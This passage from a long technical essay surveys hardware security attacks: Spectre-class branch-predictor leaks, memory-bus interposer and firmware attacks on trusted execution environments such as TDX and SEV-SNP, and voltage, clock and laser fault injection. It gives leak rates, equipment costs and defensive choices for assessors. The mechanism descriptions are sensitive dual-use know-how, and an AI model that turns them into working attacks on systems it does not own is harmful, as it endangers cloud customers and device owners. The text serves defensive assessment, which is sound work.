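Spectre is therefore a consequence of design choices more than a bug. Engineers chose to let processors guess the outcome of a branch because waiting up to 100 nanoseconds at every unresolved one would make them far slower. They also chose not to undo the changes a wrong guess makes to the cache, which had seemed to affect only speed. A manufacturer can repair a bug by making the chip match its specification, but no specification covered this behavior.

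Meltdown, made public alongside Spectre, is closer to an ordinary bug. On affected processors, a program could try to read kernel memory directly, and the processor passed the value to the next few instructions before blocking the unauthorized read. Kernel developers responded by removing most kernel memory from the program's address map, and later processors fixed the flaw in hardware. Spectre version 2 exploits indirect branches, which take their destination from a register or from memory, so the processor has to predict it. An attacker who controls that prediction can make the kernel speculatively run any piece of code that happens to leak data, known as a disclosure gadget. Data-sampling attacks collect data left in the small buffers that carry data into and out of a core. The attacker can't choose an address and has to search through whatever data the buffers contain, and the kernel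 can clear them before another program runs on the core.

Most of the recent failures involve version 2.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence against version 1 is a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it knows the result of a check. A barrier after every check would lose much of the speed gained from speculation, so developers have to find all the places where an attacker could exploit a wrong guess and add barriers only there. An alternative that slows the program less is to mask the number being checked, using arithmetic that forces it into the valid range even when the guess is wrong.

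Kernels first defended against Spectre version 2 with retpoline, which replaces each indirect branch with a sequence whose prediction is harmless. Retpoline was slow, and manufacturers replaced it with hardware, called eIBRS on Intel processors, that keeps predictions made in ordinary programs from affecting the kernel. In 2022, Barberis, Frigo and colleagues showed in *Branch History Injection* that programs could still influence the kernel's predictions through the record of recent branches, which the hardware did not keep separate for programs and the kernel.

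Software can also flush the predictor with a command called IBPB. Wiebing and Giuffrida, in *Training Solo*, note that this is too slow to run on every kernel entry, so by default systems do it only when switching between processes or virtual machines. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that faulty microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) let some predictions survive the flush on two Intel core designs.

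In constant-time code, the branches taken and the addresses read do not depend on secrets. Such code takes skill to write and can run slower. It protects a key from an attacker who times the encryption code, but a Spectre attack can make other code read the same key from memory.

Separating customers' workloads avoids the need to trust any of these mechanisms. Many processors run two threads on each core (hyperthreading), and these threads share caches and predictors. Turning hyperthreading off reduces throughput, and giving each customer a whole machine is much more expensive.

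| Defence | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers and masking | A delay at each protected check; work to find them all | Checks that nobody protected |
| Isolating the predictor | Little | Predictions that the kernel's own code creates |
| Flushing the predictor | Slower running after each flush | Predictions planted after the flush |
| Constant-time code | Programming effort, sometimes speed | Speculative reads by other code |
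| One thread per core | Throughput | Caches shared between cores |
| A separate machine | Idle hardware | Outside code that the owner runs on it |

Wiebing and Giuffrida found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 do not speculatively execute past indirect branches in the kernel. Intel offers a setting with a similar effect on some chips but leaves it off by default.

### Three failures of isolation in 2025

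*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) defeated isolation by exploiting a timing error inside the processor. Intel chips label each prediction with its privilege level, but they update the predictor with a delay. If a program enters the kernel before the update is complete, the chip can label the program's prediction as the kernel's. The attack read kernel memory on six generations of Intel processors, at 5.6 KiB per second on the Raptor Cove design. Similar errors broke the separation between a virtual machine and its host, and also broke the command that flushes the predictor.

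Only new microcode could fix the Branch Privilege Injection flaw. *Xen Security Notice 3 (CVE-2024-45332) Intel Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) warned users of Xen, software that runs virtual machines, that no software defence was available. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reported that the microcode update made no measurable difference on standard benchmarks.

This flaw was a bug, since the chip failed to provide the isolation Intel had promised. *Training Solo*, published the same month, showed that even perfect isolation would not be enough. Isolation stops an attacker's code from training the kernel's predictions, so Wiebing and Giuffrida made the kernel train itself. Linux lets any user load small filter programs, which the kernel runs to check system calls. An attacker can choose filters that shape the record of recent branches and steer a later prediction. The attack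 leaked 1.7 KB per second on Lunar Lake, then Intel's newest generation.

The study also found that on several Intel generations, direct branches, which have a fixed destination, can train the prediction for indirect ones. The designers of the isolation had not allowed for this. Training with direct branches raised the leak rate to 17 KB per second on 10th- and 11th-generation chips and let a test program read the memory of a virtual machine's host at 8.5 KB per second.

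According to *Training Solo*, a summary by the researchers' group, VUSec, the history-based attack affects every Intel processor with eIBRS and some Arm ones. Intel added an instruction that separates the history before a point from what comes after, and issued microcode to fix the flush. To avoid the direct-branch flaw, Intel and Linux engineers moved indirect branches to the upper half of their cache lines, where it has no effect.

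VMScape, a September 2025 paper from ETH Zurich, describes an attack on cloud servers. A customer's virtual machine runs under a hypervisor, software that divides a computer between several such machines. On Linux, part of the hypervisor is an ordinary program called QEMU. VMScape found that the branch predictor in every AMD Zen processor, up to Zen 5, did not distinguish the host's code from the customer's. Intel's older Coffee Lake processors were also affected. The paper's abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, reports reading QEMU's memory, including disk encryption keys, at 32 bytes per second on Zen 4. SC Media reports 98.7% accuracy, a 43% success rate and a total time of under 13 minutes.

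Linux's existing defence flushed the predictor when switching between programs, but QEMU can start running after a virtual machine stops without such a switch. Linux now flushes in that case too, with a typical overhead of about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) advises customers to install the Linux update. Security researcher Solar Designer's *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (2025) quotes kernel documentation with a longer list of affected Intel processors, including Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer. The documentation adds that complete protection on machines with hyperthreading also requires separating the two threads' predictions.

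### The gap between clearing and use

Attacks can exploit the gap between clearing a predictor and using it. Trujillo and Yan, at MIT, named these attacks TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use".

When a function finishes, it returns to the code that called it, and the processor predicts where that is. On AMD chips from Zen 1 to Zen 4, Linux overwrites the prediction with a harmless one just before every return, leaving a gap of only two instructions. But a processor can pause for an interrupt at almost any point, and ordinary programs can set timers that cause interrupts. Trujillo and Yan timed an interrupt to land in the gap. While the kernel handled the interrupt, they used an older AMD flaw called Inception to plant a new prediction, which the kernel used when it resumed. They made the gap easier to hit by pushing the two instructions out of the cache, which slowed them down.

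On a Zen 2 machine with all of Linux's default defences on, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second. It first needed a median of about nine minutes to find the kernel's code and data, whose locations Linux randomises. It found the file that stores password hashes in five of ten attempts, with an average search time of 18 minutes. Its reads were 91.97% accurate. If that figure applies to each byte independently, one reading of a 32-byte key would be entirely right only about 7% of the time (0.9197³² ≈ 0.07), so an attacker would have to read the key several times and compare the results.

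The results on other processors were weaker. The method caused no wrong predictions on Zen 4, although interrupts could be timed just as accurately there. On two Intel processors it caused wrong predictions in 0.037% and 0.22% of attempts, but only in test code that the researchers had added to the kernel, with the gap artificially widened. They did not build a complete attack on Intel. An Intel defence that had failed on Arrow Lake held on the older Raptor Lake, so readers cannot tell from a defence's name how a particular chip implements it.

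AMD has released a patch through operating-system updates, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel says that its existing guidance covers the problem and that it plans no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan point out that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the attack. Arm told them that it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

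Clearing the predictor again when the interrupt ends should fix this on AMD. On older Intel chips it could help the attacker, because the Intel version of the attack depends on the branch history being the same each time, and clearing makes it the same. Intel's new history instruction should avoid this problem on recent chips. Keeping interrupts off throughout the kernel would make Linux too unresponsive, but the seL4 kernel already does this and checks for interrupts only at chosen points. That should prevent this attack on seL4, though Trujillo and Yan tested only Linux.

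### Stale predictions in just-in-time compilers

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Browsers use one for JavaScript, and Linux uses one for its filters. These compilers often replace old code with new code in the same memory. The processor then runs the new instructions correctly, as the ISA requires, but its predictor may still hold an entry point from the old code. The processor can therefore jump speculatively into the middle of the new code, past a safety check or even partway through an instruction.

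VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) describes an attack that used Linux filters to read arbitrary memory on modern Intel processors at 8 bytes per second and extracted the administrator's password hash. The attack also worked with an optional Linux setting turned on that is meant to make such attacks harder.

In Firefox, the group estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second but did not build a full attack. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, the software's own activity erased the stale predictions before the researchers could use them. Kovacs (2026) names three manufacturers in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, but the leak rate VUSec measured is for Intel.

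The hardware companies answered that software should use the flushing commands that already exist. Linux now flushes the predictor on every core when a filter reuses memory that held an earlier filter, and tries to avoid such reuse. Oracle has also deployed a fix.

A proof about a JIT compiler can establish that every memory access in the generated code comes after a check, but this ordering doesn't protect memory if the processor speculatively starts executing at a point past the check.

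### Spectre on RISC-V

A good deal of verified software targets RISC-V, including seL4 and the xv6 kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified. In August 2026, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reported that tests found Spectre vulnerabilities in every commercially available RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order: SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920. Many people had considered commercial RISC-V chips too simple for Spectre. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) gives the leak rate from the Linux kernel on the C910 as 338 bytes per second.

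Compilers, operating systems and applications for RISC-V mostly lack the Spectre defences developed over years for Intel, AMD and Arm, and the instruction set has no dedicated speculation barrier. As a stopgap, the researchers tested which existing instructions happen to halt speculation on these chips. Linux has accepted several of their patches, and SC Media reports that both manufacturers are addressing the findings.

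A summary of the FOSDEM talk *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?* reports strong timing channels even in simpler RISC-V processors that execute instructions strictly in order. It also describes a tool that runs the same instructions on eight commercial processors and compares the results. The tool found GhostWrite, a bug in the C910 that lets any program write directly to physical memory. It could not have found Spectre, because it compares only results.

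### From leak rates to losses

These rates sound slow, but keys are small. At 338 bytes per second, reading a 32-byte key takes 32 ÷ 338 ≈ 0.09 seconds, about a tenth of a second. A gigabyte takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ 338 ≈ 2.96 million seconds, or 34 days. The same calculation for the other attacks gives:

| Attack | Processor | Bytes per second | 32-byte key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Solo, direct branches | Intel 10th–11th generation | 17,000 | 0.002 s | 16 hours |
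| Branch Privilege Injection | Intel Raptor Cove | 5,734 | 0.006 s | 2 days |
| Training Solo, branch history | Intel Lunar Lake | 1,700 | 0.02 s | 7 days |
| Spectre on RISC-V | T-Head C910 | 338 | 0.09 s | 34 days |
| VMScape | AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 1 s | 1 year |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel | 8 | 4 s | 4 years |
| TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 6 s | 5.8 years |

Even the slowest attack can read a key in seconds, but copying a large database is practical only with the fastest. These times exclude the search for the key, which often takes longest. On Zen 2, finding the password file took 18 minutes on average, and reading 100 bytes of it would take another 18 seconds. Branch Target Reuse searches only a small part of memory, because it follows the kernel's records from one program to the next until it reaches the right one.

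### Why few known attacks is weak evidence

In May 2025 Intel said it knew of no real-world exploits of this class of flaws. In August 2026 it said it had observed no complete real-world TONTOU attack on its processors. *New hardware vulnerability in Intel processors*, from the security company Kaspersky, says attacks like Spectre have a rather narrow use but still carry a nonzero risk.

This is good evidence that ordinary criminals have easier options, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. To exploit these flaws, an attacker needs code running on the machine, a method tuned to its processor and kernel, and often several attempts. Manufacturers also usually learn of the flaws months before the public, so many machines have a fix by the time the details appear. For a typical office computer with current updates, Spectre is a minor concern.

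The lack of reported speculation and timing attacks is weak evidence that nobody has used one. Reading memory through the cache changes no files and leaves no entry in ordinary logs, and a stolen key looks the same however the thief obtained it. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice 1% of successful attacks. The probability that fifty attacks would all go unnoticed is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

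The record of attacks also comes from systems with plenty of software bugs to exploit, so it is weak evidence of what attackers will do once a verified kernel removes the easier routes. Cloud attacks have become more realistic as well. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* notes that earlier research on virtual machines assumed the attacker had already put malware on the host, and so had compromised it before the attack began. VMScape requires only a rented virtual machine.

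### Checking a particular machine

A check for speculation and timing leaks should first establish whose code runs on the machine. A controller that runs only its owner's programs gives attackers few opportunities to exploit these leaks. Cloud servers and computers with web browsers are more exposed because they run strangers' code by design.

If outside code does run there, the assessor needs the exact processor model and the versions of its microcode and operating system. Linux provides a status file for each known flaw, including VMScape, that shows which defence is active. The file does not show whether the defence works, and Trujillo and Yan's test machines had all the default defences on. A cloud customer cannot check the host from inside a virtual machine, because Linux does not assess VMScape there. The customer has to ask the provider whether the host has the fix and whether customers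 ever share a core.

Training Solo, VMScape and TONTOU have published test code that an assessor can run on a spare machine of the same model. A leak shows that the tested configuration is vulnerable. As with Rowhammer, a clean result rules out only the attack tested. For processors, it also holds only until the next microcode or kernel update, which can change both the defences and the code available to an attacker.

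When there are only a few valuable secrets, moving them to a separate machine is more dependable than testing the processor for leaks. None of the attacks in the table can reach a signing key on a separate machine that runs no outside code, provided other machines can request signatures but never receive the key.

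## Checking encrypted servers against someone who can touch them

Moving a key to a separate machine protects it from other customers' code, but not from whoever runs that machine. In a cloud, the provider runs it, and its staff can replace the operating system, open the case and swap the memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep data safe even from them.

### What a TEE promises

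Encryption can protect data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute with it. A TEE keeps the decrypted data inside the processor chip. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as a separation of roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The provider's hypervisor still decides when protected code runs and which memory it gets, but it should not be able to read or change the contents of that memory. An encryption engine encrypts each block of data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that stays in the chip. Someone who taps the wires between the chip and memory sees only ciphertext.

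Attestation lets a distant customer check which software the TEE is running:

1. When a virtual machine starts, the chip computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software it loaded.
2. On request, the chip puts the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the customer can trace back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
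4. If both are right, the customer sends the passwords, keys or data that the software needs.

The measurement is the customer's evidence that the server is running the program that was proved correct. If an attacker can forge the report, the customer no longer has any reason to think the proof applies.

### Why servers gave up freshness

Memory protection can offer three properties. Confidentiality means an observer learns nothing about the data. Integrity means the processor detects whether someone else has altered the data. Freshness means the processor gets back the latest value it wrote, not an older one.

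Data can pass an integrity check and still be out of date. Suppose a program stores an account balance of 100 and later overwrites it with 20. An attacker who kept a copy of the first ciphertext can put it back. It decrypts correctly to 100, and any authentication code stored with it is also correct, because the processor produced both. To detect the switch, the chip has to store some information about the latest version.

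The original SGX, made for PCs, did this with a counter for every block of memory, which went up at each write. There were too many counters to fit on the chip, so most of them were in memory too, protected by further counters, in a tree whose root stayed on the chip. The cost of such a tree grows with the memory it covers. Suppose blocks are 64 bytes and each block of counters covers eight blocks below it. Then 512 MB of data needs eight levels of counters and a terabyte needs twelve. The counters take up

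1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

as much space as the data, or about 146 GB for a terabyte. A read may also have to check several levels before it reaches a counter that the chip already holds.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that server chips dropped these protections when Intel raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The newer encryption is also deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This leaves even confidentiality incomplete, because an observer who can't decrypt the ciphertext can still see when a value repeats.

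### Two attacks on DDR4 memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, so that the signals pass through it. In autumn 2025, two groups used interposers to attack servers with DDR4 memory for far less than the roughly $170,000 that earlier work had given as the cost of the setup. The earlier figure had made the attack seem practical only for governments and well-funded laboratories.

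Battering RAM uses a board that changes the address signals, so that a request for one memory location reaches another. Because the processor cannot check the data's integrity or freshness, it accepts whatever comes back. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack. According to KU Leuven, the board cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but these did not stop Battering RAM.

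WireTap passively records ciphertext on its way to memory and uses repetitions in it to work out secrets, including the key with which an SGX server signs its attestation reports. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the attack's cost at about $1,000. Each server has its own signing key, so a theft exposes only one server's identity. But Keysight points out that a customer cannot tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key, so one compromised server casts doubt on all the others.

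### TEE.fail and the repeated ciphertext

Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap. Chuang and colleagues tapped it for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Their interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and TDX needs at least 16. They therefore modified the server's operating system to place the data of interest on the monitored channel.

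They then attacked digital signatures. A common signing method prepares a small table of values and repeatedly picks one, using a few bits of a secret number each time. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry and later recognises which one the program picked, which reveals those bits. With enough of them, the attacker can recover the signing key. Constant-time code hides which addresses the program reads, but it does not prevent this attack, because the chosen value still passes through memory, where its ciphertext identifies it.

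Both SGX and TDX attestation depend on a single Intel-signed enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted its key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software that ran with no protection. They also passed off a report from an Nvidia graphics card in a different computer as their own, which matters to anyone who rents such cards to run a private AI model. On AMD's newest servers, they took signing keys from a protected virtual machine even with ciphertext hiding on. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but not a probe attached to the wires.

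The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and brief, one-time physical access to the machine. According to a news report that Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes.

### How DDRop makes a write disappear

TEE.fail could read memory traffic but not change it, and it had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. DDRop, made public in September 2026, runs at full DDR5 speed and changes what memory holds. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts per device for a batch of ten, not counting labour or development.

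A DDR5 module checks each command it receives for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and raises an alert so that the processor can try again. The DDRop board introduces an error into a write command and then blocks the alert. The module discards the write, the processor continues as if the write had succeeded, and the old data stays in memory.

The old data still decrypts because the encryption depends only on the address and the key, and neither has changed. The engine would need a record of the latest version to detect that the data is old, and encryption without freshness doesn't keep one.

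On TDX, DDRop targets page tables, as the Rowhammer attacks did. Trusted Intel firmware manages the page tables of protected virtual machines, and the hypervisor cannot edit them. The firmware fills each new table with empty entries before adding it. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker had left there. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address. Proving the firmware correct would not prevent this, just as verifying a kernel does not prevent Rowhammer.

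De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. One was to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the hypervisor may read its memory. The debug setting is a single bit in a record encrypted with the victim's key. The attacker doesn't have that key, so anything they write there decrypts to random bits, and the debug bit comes out as 1 half the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of success after *n* of them is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. After five attempts it is

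1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969, or about 97%.

The hypervisor then copies the memory in readable form, and the attacker restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation report looks the same as before.

The other use was to forge a report. The attacker starts a virtual machine that contains a backdoor and replaces its measurement with that of trusted software. The attacker doesn't have to guess anything, because this machine's record uses the attacker's own key.

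TDX has two integrity modes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the team read a victim's memory and switched on its debug mode only under the default, logical integrity. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents tampering between virtual machines with different keys. It does not stop the forged report, because the attacker tampers only with their own machine. A customer who requires cryptographic integrity is therefore better protected while a virtual machine is running, but may still send the next set of secrets to an impostor.

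After the DDR4 attacks, Intel said that cryptographic integrity mitigated the underlying flaw, as Keysight reported. DDRop shows that this is only partly true on DDR5.

| Attack | What the memory protection lacks | Cost | Memory | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Integrity and freshness | Under €50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Ciphertext that never repeats | About $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX |
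| TEE.fail | Ciphertext that never repeats | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | Freshness | $159 in parts | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

The price has fallen from $170,000 to $159, a factor of about 1,000. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the older one is for a complete setup that only listens. De Meulemeester and colleagues have also published the board designs and firmware, so later attackers do not have to repeat the development work. Money is no longer much of an obstacle, so the main one is getting physical access to the server.

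### Attacks on AMD servers without a visit

Some attacks get similar results without an interposer. SEV-SNP relies on a security co-processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The co-processor reaches memory through the Infinity Fabric, AMD's network for carrying data between parts of the chip. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from researchers at ETH Zurich, traces the weakness to the provider's start-up firmware and hypervisor, which configure this network. That arrangement was reasonable when everyone trusted them, but SEV-SNP treats both as potentially hostile and still lets them change where data goes.

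Mior, made public in November 2026, exploits this during start-up, when the co-processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. According to *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, the attacker reroutes the co-processor's reads and writes to a device they control. The team used a graphics card, which could return the expected values if the co-processor read them back. Start-up finishes without errors, but part of the real table remains unset. The hypervisor can then change the protections and turn on debugging for a virtual machine that forbids it.

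The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one. They tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

There are three related attacks. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, misroutes the co-processor's writes so that the co-processor wrongly treats the system as initialised. BreakFAST redirects those writes into the network that configures the chip. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) instead changes a setting so that the co-processor ignores newer values in the main cores' caches and works with stale memory. Its outcome resembles DDRop's, including a switch to debug mode, but the attack needs only control of the hypervisor and succeeded every time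 on the two processors tested.

AMD treats these as flaws to fix. It accepted that Staleus falls within SEV-SNP's scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traces Fabricked to a missing check in the co-processor's firmware. For Mior, AMD released co-processor firmware in August 2026 and planned to give server makers the wider platform update in December. The server maker and then the provider must pass that update on before customers get it, so many servers probably don't have it yet.

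In August 2026, the security researcher Christopher Domas published Skitter Creek Bath Salts, a related attack on older AMD processors. The memory controller translates each physical address into a position in the memory chips. Antipov (2026), in *Используете ПК на процессоре AMD?*, describes how changing one bit in the controller's settings alters that translation. The processor checks permissions before the translation, so an address that a program is allowed to use can then lead to a protected cell. Domas reached memory reserved for the security co-processor and for a system mode that even the operating system cannot access.

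The attacker must already control the kernel, and the affected chips date from the first half of the 2010s. AMD no longer supports them and will not issue a fix. Nobody has shown that the method works on current EPYC servers. It gives an assessor a second example of a check that comes too early, because a later stage, which the attacker can configure, determines where the data goes.

### A dispute over the threat model

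Intel and AMD consider physical attacks with interposers out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement on the attack, repeats this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for planning none against an address attack that the Leuven group reported. DDRop is also out of scope under this position.

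Schneier replies that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to guard against. Intel's own publicity partly supports him. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, an Intel article, Valamehr (2026) says TDX aims to protect workloads even against "compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". A malicious insider at a data centre may well have a key to the server room. Chuang and colleagues add that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, provided it passes attestation.

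The manufacturers did publish the limit, and the protection is useful within it. An intruder who takes over a hypervisor remotely is a more common danger than a technician with an interposer, and a patched TEE makes that intruder's work much harder. But losing data to a dropped write is just as bad for a customer as losing it to Staleus, and customers can expect a fix only for Staleus.

Part of the difference is probably practical. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that AMD patched one physical attack with new firmware, even though it considered the attack outside the threat model. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors.

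### Choices for an assessor

Testing is less useful here than for Rowhammer, where two cards of the same model can differ greatly. The design omits the protection, so every server of an affected type lacks it. The assessor can look up the processor, the TEE and the integrity mode, then concentrate on who can reach the machine.

Attestation still helps against software attacks. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how customers can use it after a security update. A customer who refuses to send secrets to servers with old firmware avoids the flaws that the manufacturer has fixed. But attestation cannot reveal an interposer, as TEE.fail demonstrated on a fully updated machine.

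De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker could install a board through insiders or contractors, by tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by the authorities. An assessor should ask the provider who may open a server, whether anyone may do so alone, and who supervises repairs. One visit of a few minutes is enough to install a board, so the rules have to cover every visit.

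Tamper-evident seals and switches can show that someone has opened a server's case. Fitting a board under a memory module normally means shutting the server down, so an unexplained outage is a reason to inspect it. Checking the memory's speed might have exposed TEE.fail but would miss DDRop. Inspection can find a board that is still there, but it can't reveal that someone copied an attestation signing key earlier. A hardware security module, a sealed device built to resist tampering, is a better place for a few valuable keys than a general-purpose server.

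Soldering the memory to the board makes an interposer harder to fit. Readers of Schneier's post objected that an attacker could clip a probe onto the chip's pins, and that attestation doesn't show whether the memory is soldered.

Programmers can change their software to store a changing counter next to each piece of data, so that its ciphertext does not repeat. One proposal adds 64 bits of counter for every 64 bits of data, which halves the usable memory. Such counters would hinder WireTap and TEE.fail but would not stop DDRop, which doesn't need to recognise ciphertext.

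**Freshness trees.** A tree of counters would detect when an attacker drops writes or puts back old data. Server chips lack one because it takes up space and slows them down, and adding one would require new processors. A designer could reduce the space and slowdown by covering only page tables and the records that hold measurements and debug settings. This should defeat the published attacks on TDX, though an attacker could still drop writes to the customer's own data.

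An attestation report identifies the software a server runs, but not where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. An attacker could divert such a connection so that the customer checked a genuine server but encrypted data for a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

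Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE networks are now adding checks that a server is in a recognised cloud data centre. A stricter version accepts only specific processors that the customer knows are in secure places. Both checks keep out a hobbyist with an interposer at home, but they don't protect against the data centre's own technicians. A customer who adopts either one is therefore again trusting the provider, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

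## Testing resistance to deliberately induced faults

An interposer changes data on its way to or from memory. Someone who can touch a device can also cause faults in the processor itself by briefly disturbing its power supply or clock, or by aiming an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at it. Rowhammer causes faults in memory through repeated accesses, but a fault inside the processor can affect any step of a program, including the comparison that checks a password.

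The attacker is often a thief or the device's owner. *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists hacks of a smart meter, a Starlink satellite terminal and the Nintendo Switch console.

### How a circuit comes to store a wrong value

A processor works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small circuits called flip-flops store one bit each. Between ticks, the stored bits pass through logic gates, and the next flip-flops store the result. The result has to arrive slightly before the tick, by a margin called the setup time, so

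gate delay + setup time ≤ clock period.

A 150 MHz clock has a period of 6.67 ns. If the slowest path through the gates to a flip-flop takes 5.5 ns and the flip-flop's setup time is 0.5 ns, the total of 6.0 ns fits within the period and the chip works. A brief voltage dip makes the transistors switch more slowly. If it slows the gates by 20%, the total rises to 7.1 ns, and the flip-flop may store an old or half-finished value.

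A clock glitch breaks the same rule by making a tick come early. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which voltage and clock glitches produced identical faults. An electromagnetic pulse creates a brief voltage in a small part of the chip, which can delay signals there or disturb flip-flops as they store a value. A laser can flip a bit directly, without affecting timing, because its light creates a current in the transistors it hits.

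The effect of a wrong bit depends on where it is. In a data register, it corrupts a calculation. In an instruction the processor is about to execute, it can turn that instruction into one with no useful effect, so the program effectively skips a step. If that step was the jump to "access denied", the program continues as if the password had been correct.

Most disturbances don't produce a fault an attacker can use. Weak ones leave the program running normally and strong ones reset the chip, so the attacker has to find the narrow range in between and time the disturbance correctly.

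### Comparing the methods

Liu and colleagues estimated costs from retail prices and took success rates from individual experiments:

| Method | Precision | Equipment | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Good in time, but affects much of the chip | $50–600 | Contact with the supply or clock line | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A small area | $4,000 to over $10,000 | A coil close to the chip | About 2% |
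| Laser | Sometimes a single bit | $500 to over $50,000 | Package opened to expose the silicon | Near 100% |

The success rates come from different chips, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods. Laser prices vary most. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* puts commercial laser stations at up to $150,000 and an open-source design at about $500.

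A low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Liu and colleagues compare an attack that works 1% of the time at 10 attempts a minute with one that works 0.1% of the time at 1,000 a minute. The first takes ten minutes on average to succeed, and the second takes one.

### Causing faults with power-management software

Processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power, and attackers can induce some faults using only these controls. In 2017 the CLKscrew attack used the frequency control to break into TrustZone, Arm's protected execution environment. Plundervolt, V0LTpwn and VoltJockey later attacked Intel's SGX similarly, by lowering the voltage while an enclave was computing. According to *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020), Plundervolt could reconstruct complete encryption keys with very little calculation. *V0LTpwn* (2019)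 also reports exploitable faults in ordinary programs and kernel code. Its attack kept the core's other thread busy, which heated the core and made faults more likely.

The attacker needs control of the operating system, but SGX is meant to protect enclaves even from an attacker who has it. Intel issued microcode that disables the voltage control and lets a remote customer confirm through attestation that it is disabled.

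*PMFault* (2023) describes two ways around the fix. The VoltPillager attack needs physical access because it connects two wires to the link between the processor and its voltage regulator. PMFault instead goes through a server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. It can cause faults in the processor or permanently damage it. Earlier work had found software weaknesses in such controllers from Supermicro, Dell, HP and Lenovo.

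A verified kernel can keep ordinary programs away from the processor's voltage control. But the management controller runs its own firmware, which the kernel's proof does not cover.

### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

RSA is a widely used method for digital signatures. The public key contains an exponent *e* and a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. The signer uses a secret exponent *d* to turn a message *x* into a signature *S* = *x*ᵈ mod *N*, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that *S*ᵉ mod *N* = *x*. An attacker who learns *p* or *q* can work out *d* and sign any message.

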